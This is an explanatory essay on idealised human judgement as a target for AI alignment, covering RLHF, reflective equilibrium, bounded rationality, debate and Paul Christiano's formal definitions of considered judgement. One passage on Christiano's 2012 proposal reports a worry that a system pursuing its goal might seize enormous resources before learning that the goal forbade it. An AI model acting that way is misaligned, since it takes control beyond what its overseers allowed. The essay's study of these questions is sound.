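# Idealised human reasoning as a target for AI alignment

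## Why aim at what a person would conclude rather than what they say now?

Idealised human reasoning is one proposal from artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems reliably do what people want. Under this proposal, a system should give the answer a person would reach if they could first see every relevant line of reasoning they would pursue given enough time. The main rival proposal, which is simpler, is to ask people what they want and aim at what they say.

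The simpler idea is close to how developers train chatbots today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and label the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people would label as better. Some developers have another AI system do the labelling. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle. Human labels also depend a good deal on who is labelling. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two public datasets of such comparisons and argues that annotators have too much unexamined latitude to decide which answer is "better" when the principles they are supposed to apply conflict.

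### Target and method

An alignment target is what a system should aim at, and a method is a procedure for training the system to aim at it, at least approximately. "Give the answer the user will approve of" is a target, and RLHF is a method that tends to produce systems with roughly that aim. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written at OpenAI, says that researchers need a satisfactory definition of human values, data about those values that fits the definition, and learning algorithms that generalise from the data. The definition is the target, and the data and algorithms are part of the method. Irving and Askell add that any alignment scheme is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned.

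It helps to distinguish an alignment target from the method used to reach it, because either can be bad while the other is good. Several methods can also share a target. For example, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, names honesty as the approximate target of three otherwise different research programmes.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad separate the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of which values to intend, and they think the normative problem has had relatively little attention. They also doubt that human preferences are the right target, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Idealisation may not resolve this worry, since a sadist with unlimited time to think may only become a more consistent sadist. Irving and Askell leave open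 whether an objective standard of good action exists, but they argue that nobody can yet train a system on one, so the available targets are human ones.

### Four ways a direct answer falls short

Irving and Askell give four reasons why people will not reliably answer direct questions correctly, even questions about their own values.

The first reason is bias. A direct answer mostly reflects fast, heuristic judgement, but we would like it to reflect slow deliberation as well. OpenAI's short announcement of *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) gives two examples: people's ratings of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally", and people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex. Irving and Askell also discuss a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent around 5,000 résumés in reply to real job advertisements and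 randomly gave each one a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. The experimenters had in effect asked employers directly whether to call each applicant back, and a system that learned from the answers would also have learned the discrimination. Many of those employers would presumably not defend the pattern if someone showed it to them. Idealisation is attractive mainly because of this gap between what people do when asked and what they would stand by.

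People also lack knowledge. Whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions require knowledge of more fields than any one person has mastered. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) emphasises this limit most, arguing that an AI system's likely advantage over people comes less from computation than from learning facts that people have not. If that is right, it counts against any idealisation that gives a person only more time, because thinking for longer does not by itself supply a missing fact.

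People also have a limited capacity for thought, and some questions take more computation than a person can manage, such as finding the best move in chess or Go, or designing the best transit system for a city. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can still contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. For a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may also be mistaken, and the person may not be able to tell. For example, judging a Go move proposed by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, takes a player about as strong as AlphaZero.

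The fourth reason is that the correct answer can vary between communities. In a trust game, one player (the investor) hands money to another (the trustee), who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct answer may be to return at least half. Irving and Askell suggest that a researcher could find this out by asking people who had played before how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. This case differs somewhat from bias, ignorance and limited capacity, since there need be nothing wrong with anybody's thinking. The difficulty is knowing whom to ask and how to word the question, and an outsider who reflected alone for a long time might still get the answer wrong.

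Random errors in human judgement would matter little, because a learning system with enough data averages them out. Systematic errors survive training, and training can make them worse. As Irving and Askell point out, a system trained on human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people rate best. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply this point to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training for approval on such tasks removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence, until experiment and new theory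 eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues do not expect errors in alignment research to be corrected in the same way, because people might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system.

### The answer a person would give

Irving and Askell hold that in all four cases the concept of a right answer is still meaningful, although the person cannot produce that answer. To define it, they imagine that someone points out the person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, and that the person has access to all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like. Alignment could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

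They identify this with reflective equilibrium, which the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed. A person in reflective equilibrium has revised their judgements in light of one consideration after another until further reflection no longer changes them. Strictly, the term describes a settled state of a person's views, while the definition of alignment concerns the answer to a particular question. Equating the two also requires the substantive assumption that unlimited thought ends in a settled state.

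A narrower idealisation removes only the person's limits of time and attention. The person sees in advance every line of reasoning they would have pursued, and answers with all of it in mind. A line of reasoning here is a chain of considerations, objections and replies that the person would themselves count as relevant. Their answer is their idealised judgement. This idealisation does not give the person all the world's facts, and it corrects their biases only as far as their own reasoning would expose them.

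It matters that a person sees everything relevant before answering, because their view can change as they think, even if they learn nothing new about the world. Suppose someone has to decide tonight whether to serve tomorrow's lunch in the garden. The forecast predicts rain, so they plan to eat indoors. Then they remember that forecasts are often wrong, and they move lunch outside. Then they realise that forecasts are still right more often than not, and they move it back indoors. Anyone who had asked for a decision at the second step would have recorded a view that the person soon abandoned, by their own judgment and for good reason.

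In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2018) use the same chain of thoughts about a rain forecast to illustrate a definition close to idealised judgement. They work in decision analysis, where an analyst advises a client, and they want advice that the client would truly endorse. They call an argument decisive if the client would not regard any other argument as defeating it, whatever their frame of mind. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it, and the client's deliberated judgement is the set of justifiable propositions. "Forecasts predict rain" is not decisive for this client, because "forecasts are often wrong" defeats it. A longer argument, that forecasts predict rain and are more often right than wrong, though often wrong, can be decisive. The client's own standards determine which arguments defeat others, but the client may currently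 reject a proposition that belongs to their deliberated judgement because they have not met the argument for it.

The definition depends on which arguments count. Cailloux and Meinard allow a practical reading, which counts only the arguments available around the time of the decision, and an idealistic one, which counts every argument anyone could ever raise, including undiscovered ones. Idealised judgement falls somewhere between these readings because it covers the lines of argument that this particular person would pursue. Nobody has written most of them down, and the person would need years to reach some of them.

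More than one answer can remain justifiable after full deliberation. If two equally credible forecasts disagree and the client has nothing else to go on, then both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" are justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard do prove that every proposition under consideration is either justifiable or indefensible, provided four conditions hold. First, no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments. Second, no chain of counter-arguments is endless. Third, the client wavers over whether one argument defeats another only when some further argument counts against the attacking one. Fourth, where an objection can always be decisively answered, the client would accept a fuller version of the original argument that includes the answer. These conditions are easy to accept for a decision about a garden lunch, but the second is a strong assumption for a large moral or political question.

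Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If Sugden is right, removing the errors need not uncover an answer that already existed. Irving and Askell also expect disagreement between individuals and cultures to persist after reflection. They think an aligned system should recognise what it does not know and prefer actions that turn out acceptably however the uncertainty resolves, or else wait and let people deliberate further. They admit that waiting is sometimes impossible (a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other), but think that for long-term safety inaction is usually possible.

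### From the ideal to something people can do

Nobody can collect idealised judgements as training data. Irving and colleagues describe the reason for an answer as the entire tree of points and counterpoints that bear on it, which is far too large to show to a person. In a later online comment, Irving notes that one could in principle "take all branches and do the full exponential work", and presents the methods he has worked on as faster ways to evaluate the same large computation. On this view, the whole tree determines the target, and the methods are ways to reach it without examining every branch.

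Such shortcuts are called scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided. The meaning has shifted somewhat, as two definitions quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to use limited oversight effectively when human attention is scarce. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The later problem is harder, since hiring more supervisors does not solve it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, starts from this problem, warning that human feedback may stop being a usable way to steer systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides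 and a person judges. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

By the standard of idealised judgement, an oversight procedure works if the verdict a person reaches with its help in an hour is the one they would have reached after following every line. This standard is more demanding than checking a computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of evidence can affect how people interpret it even when all the evidence is true, so a procedure could show someone only sound considerations and still lead them away from their own considered view.

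Whether the standard is usable depends on three questions. The first is what the idealisation changes about a person and what it leaves alone, because a person altered enough is no longer a guide to what the original person would want. The second is whether a finite person can model the ideal, so that many short stretches of ordinary thought add up to what one unlimited stretch would have produced. Paul Christiano's formal version of the standard, called considered judgement, and the tree of consulting copies known as HCH both rely on the hope that they do. The third is whether hard problems divide into parts that a person can judge one at a time. A proof divides in this way, but it is much less clear that the design of a city's transit system does.

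## Which human limits does the idealisation remove, and which does it keep?

Idealised judgement should be the person's own judgement, reached under better conditions. Replacing the person with a wiser stranger might produce better answers, but they would be the stranger's. A rough test for removing a limit is whether the person would accept every step of the longer reasoning that becomes possible without it. The idealisation can remove a deadline without much trouble, but it has to keep the person's sense of what counts as a good argument, because the test depends on it.

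### Simplification and perfection

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, often describe thinkers without human limits. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A descriptive idealisation leaves out complications to make the basic structure easier to see, like the frictionless plane in a physics problem. A normative idealisation describes perfect rationality, as opposed to rationality that is good enough.

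When a frictionless model fails to predict how a real block slides, a physicist can improve it by adding friction, but adding the fact that people often contradict themselves does not improve the standard that beliefs ought to be consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses this difference to object to philosophers who defend ideal thinkers by comparing them to simplified physical models, since many of these philosophers treat the ideal as their final result and never add back the human limits they left out.

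Idealised judgement is a normative idealisation, so it should leave out limits such as tiredness. A system needs a model of tiredness if it has to predict which answer a tired person will approve of. But if it aims at what the person would conclude after full consideration, including tiredness only makes the target worse.

Normative ideals can still be more or less demanding. The ideal thinkers in Carr's field typically draw every consequence of what they believe, hold beliefs of infinitely precise strength, and revise everything at once when new evidence arrives. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, prefers a less demanding ideal, the best position a human being with human powers can reach in the actual world, rather than a god's position. He finds this attitude in Descartes, who was not troubled by the suggestion that something people are firmly convinced of might look false to God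 or an angel, because people could not even suspect such an error.

Idealised judgement lies between these two ideals. Unlike Pasnau's ideal, it gives a person more time than any human lifetime allows, but the person still reasons one step at a time, from the evidence they have and by their own standards.

### Time, memory and attention

Time is the easiest limit to remove. People already sleep on decisions, and the answer they give the next day still counts as their own. But the idealisation also has to remove fatigue, boredom and neglected duties. Otherwise, someone who thought for a thousand years would become desperate to stop, and their judgement would reflect that. Very long reflection might also change what the person values, so giving them a thousand years is harder to justify than giving them one more night.

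The Encyclopedia article reports George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the figure nearer four. People work around this limit by grouping items ("yellow dog" is easier to hold than "yellow" and "dog" separately) and by writing things down. Removing the limit is therefore much like giving the person a notebook that never fills up.

Recall is a separate problem, because memories change and interfere with one another. When Frederic Bartlett asked British readers to retell an Indigenous Canadian folk tale at longer and longer intervals, details disappeared and canoes became boats. Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about a fictional island and had half the people practise only ten. That half remembered the other ten less well than people who had practised none. Someone who works carefully through half of the considerations on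 a question may likewise remember the other half less well, and their verdict would then depend on which half they rehearsed. Few people would defend a verdict on that ground, so correcting this memory failure does not turn them into a different reasoner.

It is less clear whether the idealisation should restore evidence that the person forgot before anyone asked the question. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) distinguishes the fixed capacity of working memory, which is part of how a mind is built, from forgetting a partner's birthday, which is not. Restoring the birthday seems to repair memory, but it also adds evidence that the person no longer has. A reasonable compromise is to restore only what the person could have retrieved by searching their memory for long enough. What is restored then depends on how human memory is organised. Cherniak (1983) objected that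 philosophers had almost universally idealised memory away, treating forgetting as a concern only for teachers and engineers.

The idealisation could remove limits on attention in two ways. People can track about four or five moving objects at once, and something similar seems true of considerations in an argument. If there are ten thousand considerations, the idealisation could let the person give each one their full attention in turn and keep an accurate record of what they thought, or it could let them hold all ten thousand in view at once. Taking them in turn keeps the same reasoner, but a mind with everything in view at once is unlike anyone's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a thinker to whom all information was immediately available would reason or make inferences at all. However, a person who takes the considerations in turn must still weigh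 ten thousand recorded verdicts together at the end, with a mind that holds about seven things, and better records would not obviously help them do this.

### Consequences the person has not drawn

People fail to notice much of what follows from their own beliefs. A logically omniscient thinker would believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Many epistemologists accept logical omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, and Cherniak gave the best-known illustration of how far it exceeds human ability.

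A person's beliefs are consistent if they can all be true at once. The straightforward way to check is a truth table, which has one row for each combination of true and false among the claims the beliefs involve. Each independent claim doubles the number of rows, so 138 of them produce 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 10^25 years, roughly 800 trillion times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case.

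The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example with 140 beliefs and mistakenly describes the enormous total as the number of pairs to check. 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which one person could check in about a month of full-time work at a minute each. Checking pairs would also miss some conflicts, because three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible: the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, it is not on Monday, and it is not on Tuesday. The table is so long because a conflict can involve any number of beliefs.

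Without a limit on time, a person could complete even this table, because it is finite and every row is a simple piece of reasoning that they would accept. They would still not be logically omniscient, because each belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or Mars is made of cheese", and any other claim could replace the one about Mars. Nobody could draw all these consequences, however long they thought, and hardly anyone would try. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge is safe works out what her beliefs imply about loads and materials. Her idealised judgement contains only the consequences she would reach through lines of reasoning she would pursue, using steps she would accept.

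In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes imagines an undiscovered and extremely difficult theorem. A perfect thinker called SuperMind proves it effortlessly and believes it, while Hughes, who knows school mathematics, rationally suspends judgement. Hughes points out that whether he *can* prove the theorem depends on what one holds fixed. Perhaps he could with many years of study and drugs that do not yet exist. Idealised judgement would allow him the years of study, if he would choose to spend them that way, but not the drugs, or at least not without an argument that the person who took them was still the same reasoner.

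For mathematics, the gap may close anyway. A sufficiently patient person could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, and would eventually find a proof of Theorem X if one exists in the system they are using. Someone who thought of this procedure and was willing to follow it would end up agreeing with SuperMind about every provable theorem. Most questions people care about have no such procedure. Nobody can list and check every possible proof that a city should build trams, because there is no agreed test for when such an argument is complete.

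How a person reaches a conclusion matters as well as the conclusion itself. Carr discusses a fictional version of the mathematician Lagrange who infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is a sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so a logically omniscient thinker may make it, but most people would regard it as a lucky guess. Under idealised judgement, it also counts as a lucky guess until they have seen a proof. This makes idealised judgement a weaker ideal than omniscience, and a safer one to attribute to somebody, because it does not credit them with conclusions based on inferences they would reject.

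### Biases and standards of argument

When people judge whether someone is being irrational, they excuse some mental limits and not others. Carr lists limited computing power, storage, speed and recall among the limits they excuse, and implicit prejudice, unreliable rules of thumb, delusions and an inflated sense of one's own driving ability among those they don't. Carr doubts that there is a principled distinction between the two lists, because many biases are as universal as poor memory, and people can improve their memory and logic with practice, much as they can reduce their biases.

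Thorstad replies that cognitive science already distinguishes a mind's architecture, which stays fixed over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and strategies that run on it. People should have to answer for their beliefs and strategies but not for their architecture. The same distinction is useful for idealised judgement. The idealisation removes the architectural limits but leaves biased beliefs and bad strategies for the person's own reasoning to correct. Someone who removed the biases directly would have to decide which of the person's opinions were biases, and so would substitute their own judgement for the person's.

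How much this leaves uncorrected depends on the bias. Some biases come from haste. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. Always saying "pine" is the best policy, but people asked such questions tend to say "pine" only about 70% of the time. One explanation, which Thorstad describes, is that people draw a single sample from memory and report it. If they took a majority of three samples instead, they would say "pine" 78% of the time, and with eleven samples 92%. This bias fades as the person thinks for longer, so nobody needs to name or remove it.

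Other biases would remain however long a person had to think. People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When shown proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is, and with more time they would probably just invent more. People who use their intelligence mainly to defend what they already think do the same thing in a milder form. Idealised judgement can correct this only through doubts that the person would take seriously if they came across them.

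The idealisation also keeps the person's standards of argument. If it replaced them with better ones, it would no longer be an idealisation of that person. Carr defines someone's epistemic standards as their full set of rules for getting from evidence to belief, including rules they follow unknowingly. Two people can have different standards without either making a mistake in logic. In one of Carr's examples, one person needs to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, to be 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while another needs only 19. More thinking time won't necessarily bring them to agree, because each is applying their own rule correctly.

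People criticise and change their own standards. Carr notes that the rules someone follows may also conflict with the ones they say they endorse, as may have been true of some employers in the résumé experiment. The idealisation does not need to choose between the two sets of rules, but the person must make each revision by standards they hold at the time.

### Thought and evidence

Paul Christiano's version of idealised judgement gives people more time to think, but not information they can't work out from what they already know. He uses the mass of Mars as an example. Someone who remembers the gravitational constant and the size and period of the orbit of Phobos, one of the planet's moons, can use Newton's laws to work out that the mass is about 6.4 × 10^23 kilograms. Without these figures or a way to get them, they could not work it out however long they thought.

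Thought does let a person make better use of the evidence they have. In another of Hughes's cases, he has a large and complicated body of evidence about whether it will rain in Paris next Wednesday. The evidence supports a probability of exactly 0.67745, but he can only work out that it is between 0.5 and 0.8. With unlimited time he might narrow the range almost to a point, but he would still not know whether it was going to rain.

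Defining the ideal person instead as someone who knows every fact runs into a logical difficulty as well as a practical one. Suppose a claim is true and you are unsure of it. A rule to believe everything that is actually true then requires you to believe both the claim and that you are unsure of it. But once you believe the claim with confidence, your belief that you are unsure of it is false. Carr uses this argument to explain why even epistemologists who demand perfect rationality do not demand omniscience.

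Christiano replies that the Mars problem may not matter for his purpose, which is to guide a machine's decisions about what it should do. If the machine needs the mass of Mars, the person's considered answer may be "run an experiment", and that would be the right answer under any definition. Even if a definition stipulated that the ideal person knows the result of every possible experiment, the machine would not have those results, so it would still have to run the experiment before it could act.

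With unlimited time to think, a nineteenth-century physicist who believed in the aether might have noticed how thin the evidence for it was and designed the experiment that Michelson and Morley carried out in 1887. She could not have known in advance that they would fail to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. Her idealised judgement before the experiment would have been a plan, with a different conclusion for each possible result. Such plans grow quickly, since 20 experiments with yes-or-no results allow about a million combinations. It is simpler to run one experiment and then ask what she would conclude from the evidence so far. A system that aimed at her idealised judgement would have to ask again after each result, as a research assistant would.

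The reply works less well when nobody can run the experiment in time, or when the experiment is dangerous. The person then has to decide under uncertainty, and their idealised judgement may be well reasoned but wrong. The reply also does not help when an AI system already has the relevant facts and the person does not. The system could tell them, but they may have poor evidence about how far to trust what it says.

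The boundary between thought and evidence is not entirely sharp either. Christiano treats a sufficiently large computation as another kind of empirical fact. On this view, the 138-claim truth table is more like the mass of Mars than like an argument. The person knows how to get the answer but not what it is until somebody has done the computation. A fully unlimited thinker could do it in their head, but any real person would need a machine and would have to accept its output much as they accept a measurement.

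### Norms for finite thinkers

Theorists of bounded rationality, who study how agents with limited abilities should think, object to basing norms for people on how a thinker without limits would reason. Thorstad gives several reasons. People can't be required to carry out reasoning that is beyond them, just as they can't be required to lift a five-ton boulder. Thinking also takes time and effort, so someone who is able to do a long calculation may have better things to do. More elaborate thinking sometimes even gives worse answers, because a complicated rule can pick up accidental patterns in the evidence that a simple rule ignores.

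These theorists therefore propose different norms. Herbert Simon recommended taking the first option that is good enough, such as the first flat that meets one's needs, instead of searching for the best. John Pollock applied a similar idea to planning. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, each between two options, has about 10^90 possible plans, so Pollock advised starting with an acceptable plan and improving it piece by piece. Cherniak required only that people sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies in their beliefs, since they often have more valuable things to do, such as running the next experiment if they are researchers.

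These norms look right for people, but the ideal is still needed. Cherniak's requirement is so weak on its own that someone who removed a few inconsistencies one day a week would meet it. Carr uses an example to explain how demanding and forgiving norms can both be true. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. If she is still an hour away from the library at twenty to six, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The six o'clock deadline still applies, but the second piece of advice takes as given that she can no longer meet it.

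A target also need not be a duty. Pasnau argues that Descartes's standard of perfect knowledge, which he called *scientia*, was such a target. It required reasons so strong that no stronger reason could shake them, and Descartes thought nobody before him had achieved it outside mathematics. But he thought it insane to doubt that one has a body, and he did not want ordinary people to suspend their beliefs until they had proofs. *Scientia* was an aim for people pursuing a particular kind of inquiry. Pasnau thinks an ideal should inform everyday standards, but only after someone has worked out how much of it ordinary people can reasonably apply.

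For alignment, the target applies to what the system produces. The person does not have to reason like their idealised self, and sometimes it would be a mistake to try. If Hughes decided to believe Theorem X because SuperMind would, without any way of knowing what SuperMind had proved, he would only be guessing. The system also has limits, so it will need shortcuts. Bounded rationality is a good guide to choosing them, and idealised judgement determines whether the resulting answer is right.

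Thorstad's point about elaborate thinking is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that someone with unlimited time could sometimes reach a worse answer than someone in a hurry. The natural response is that the person with unlimited time can also consider the simple rule, understand why it works better, and use it. That is plausible for well-studied problems in statistics, but less certain for moral and political questions, where people may not be able to tell when further argument has stopped helping.

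Nobody can look up an idealised judgement, so people and machines have to estimate it. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes a rule for doing so. The rule refers to your ideal self, who has the same evidence as you and vastly greater powers of reasoning. It says you should expect more from option X than from option Y exactly when your estimate of your ideal self's expectation is higher for X. In symbols, E[X] > E[Y] exactly when E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]], where E[X] is how good you expect X to turn out and E*[X] is how good your ideal self would expect it to be, which you do not know. Clifton suspects that people who followed this rule consistently would become much less certain about which of their projects do good, because they would have to keep allowing for considerations that had not occurred to them. A system that honestly estimated a person's idealised judgement would have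 the same difficulty, and on many questions it would have to report that it did not know what the person would conclude.

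## How has idealised judgement been defined precisely?

Estimating what a person would conclude requires a definition that settles, at least in principle, what that conclusion is. "With unlimited time" is too vague because it doesn't specify where the person does the thinking, what tools they have or when they stop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, has published several definitions that specify these details.

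### A person with unlimited computing power

Christiano's definitions are all forms of indirect normativity, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* explains the term as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the idea as a formula: a powerful AI system should take the action a that maximises E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected value of U(w) given that action. U(w) is how good Christiano would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. Most of the difficulty is in defining that process.

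*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines idealised judgement mathematically. Christiano did not consider the definition an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions.

The definition starts with the simplest mathematical model that fits a record of what one person observed and how they responded. The modelled person then enters an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for centuries before producing an output. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal from 2012, Christiano explained that the output is a single number, which the AI system tries to control. The system can affect this number, even though it is produced in an imaginary world, because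 the modelled person has enough computing power to simulate the system and can choose the number after watching how it behaves.

This process can define idealised judgement without anyone having to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer could count those primes, but their number is definite, and the prime number theorem gives a good estimate. An AI system would likewise have to estimate what the modelled person would decide.

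Some of these estimates seem easy. Hardly anyone expects that a decent person would, after centuries of thought, reward a machine for torturing people, so a system that reasons as well as we do should not expect it either. A participant in the 2012 discussion objected that we may know this only because we know where the model came from. Suppose the definition replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody can in practice turn back into the data. People would still predict that the result opposed torture, but a system that had only the formal definition could not. Christiano hoped the system would realise it could learn about the modelled person by watching real people or asking them. Even then, it would start work before it had learned much. Other participants worried that it might seize enormous resources to calculate its goal before finding out that the goal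 ruled this out.

The modelled person could also go wrong. One participant compared the process to a kidnapping and said that someone locked in a box for life with a single moral question might well answer it wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could create a pleasant place to work and simulate some colleagues. Another participant thought organising a society of simulated people without letting its values drift was far too hard for one person. Christiano also pointed out that the modelled person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter morally.

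*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the designer would have to make moral choices that look like technical ones, such as whether to include hunger in the model. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes them empathetic. The designer would also have to choose how long to run the simulation, and few people have any intuition about whether five hundred years of moral thought would be better than one hundred.

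In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later wrote that newer methods had mostly superseded one part of the proposal, the idea of putting a person in a box and modelling their behaviour. He thought the more important idea was explicit extrapolation, his term for defining someone's reflective view as what they would do in a particular favourable environment.

### Considered judgement

In a later definition by Christiano, the favourable environment is much more ordinary, a few days at a computer. It is favourable because it includes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in a single step. Christiano includes the oracle because complicated questions depend on many related ones. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends in turn on each crew member. Someone could estimate the length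 better if they first learned the right answer to each of these related questions.

The oracle therefore answers any question with the person's own considered judgement, which is the answer they would have given if they had started with that question instead, with the same few days and the same oracle.

To make this exact, Christiano represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte. J is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. The person receives a question Q, and can write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and call J as often as time permits. At the end of the few days they save an answer, R[Q, J]. R[J] is the function that gives this answer for every Q, so it is what J becomes after a few days of human thought about each question. J is the person's considered judgement when

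J = R[J].

In that case the person has thought about every question with J's help and always reached the answer J already gave. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium. The term is more precise here than in Goodman and Rawls because it refers to one particular procedure. A theorem also guarantees that a settled state exists, so nobody has to assume it.

Only Q and J change. The same few days repeat, so nobody has to stay sane for centuries. If someone built a machine that computed J, they could check any particular answer by giving the person a few days with the machine and comparing the results, which nobody could do with the 2012 definition.

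### How many answers satisfy the definition?

A fixed point of R is a J for which J = R[J]. At least one exists as long as J may give random answers. There are finitely many files of up to a gigabyte, so a randomised J is a finite table of the probability of each answer to each question, and R turns one such table into another. The person can make only a limited number of calls in a few days and sees only the answers that come back, so a slight change in the probabilities in J changes those in R[J] only slightly. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to continuous transformations of this kind, and guarantees that R leaves at least one table unchanged.

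The reason is easiest to see with a single yes-or-no question. Let p be the probability that J answers yes, and f(p) the probability that the person answers yes after consulting J. Both are between 0 and 1, so the graph of f fits inside a square, and it runs without a break from the left side to the right. It must therefore meet the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where f(p) = p.

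The graph may meet the diagonal more than once, so the theorem does not guarantee a unique fixed point. But the fixed point is unique when the question is whether White can force a win from a given chess position. If it is White's move, the person asks J about the position after each legal move, and answers yes if J's answer is yes for at least one of them. If it is Black's move, they answer yes only if J's answer is yes for all of them. If the game is over, they look at the board. Any fixed point has to be right about finished games, because the person answers those without J. It then has to be right about positions from which every move ends the game, and so on backwards to the opening.

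This argument assumes that the person makes no mistakes and that no question depends on itself. Chess positions can repeat, so the person should also include the number of moves left before a drawing rule ends the game in each question.

However, the definition does not determine J's answer to the question "Will my considered judgement here be yes?" The person can only ask J the same question and repeat its answer. If J answers yes with probability p, so does the person, which means f(p) = p for every p. J could therefore answer yes always, never or 37% of the time and still satisfy the definition.

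The question "Will my considered judgement here be no?" has exactly one solution. If J returns "no", the person should answer "yes", and if J returns "yes", they should answer "no". So f(p) = 1 − p, which equals p only when p is one half. Christiano allows J to be random because a J that always gave the same answer could not satisfy the definition.

The guarantee of a fixed point also depends on the person seeing J's answers and not its probabilities. If J displayed p, somebody could decide to answer yes whenever p was below one half and no otherwise. Their graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so there would be no fixed point.

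People rarely ask about their own answers, but an ordinary question can also become circular if the person defers to J. Suppose the question is whether a city should build trams. One time in ten, the person thinks it through independently and says yes with probability 0.7. Otherwise, they ask J the same question and repeat its answer. Then f(p) = 0.07 + 0.9p, and the only fixed point is 0.7, the same probability of a yes as when the person thinks independently.

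Now suppose the person tries to be more careful by asking J three times instead of once and going with the majority. Then f(p) becomes 0.07 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³), which has three fixed points. At these points the person says yes about 9%, 44% and 97% of the time, although their independent reasoning is the same in each case. The definition does not determine which of these is their considered judgement. The obvious remedy is to allow only questions that can never lead back to themselves. Christiano would fall back on this if close scrutiny turned out not to catch harmful fixed points.

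### Building J from a predictor

Christiano also described how to implement J with an extremely good prediction algorithm called Predict. Predict takes a list of observations and returns a sample of what is likely to come next. It also has to make reasonable predictions about itself. If asked to predict what it will not predict, it should return each possibility equally often, much as J does when asked whether its answer will be no.

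The designer keeps a log L of questions, each followed by the person's answer. To find J(Q), the designer adds Q to the end of the log and has Predict fill in the next entry, so J(Q) = Predict(L + Q). One time in a hundred, the designer also chooses a training question, has the person answer it with access to J, and adds both to the log. Each question Q in the log is therefore followed by R[Q, J], the person's answer to Q when they have access to J. If Predict is perfect, it will return R[Q, J] too, so J(Q) = R[Q, J], which is the definition of considered judgement. The person answers only a small share of the questions, but their answers determine what counts as a correct prediction for the rest.

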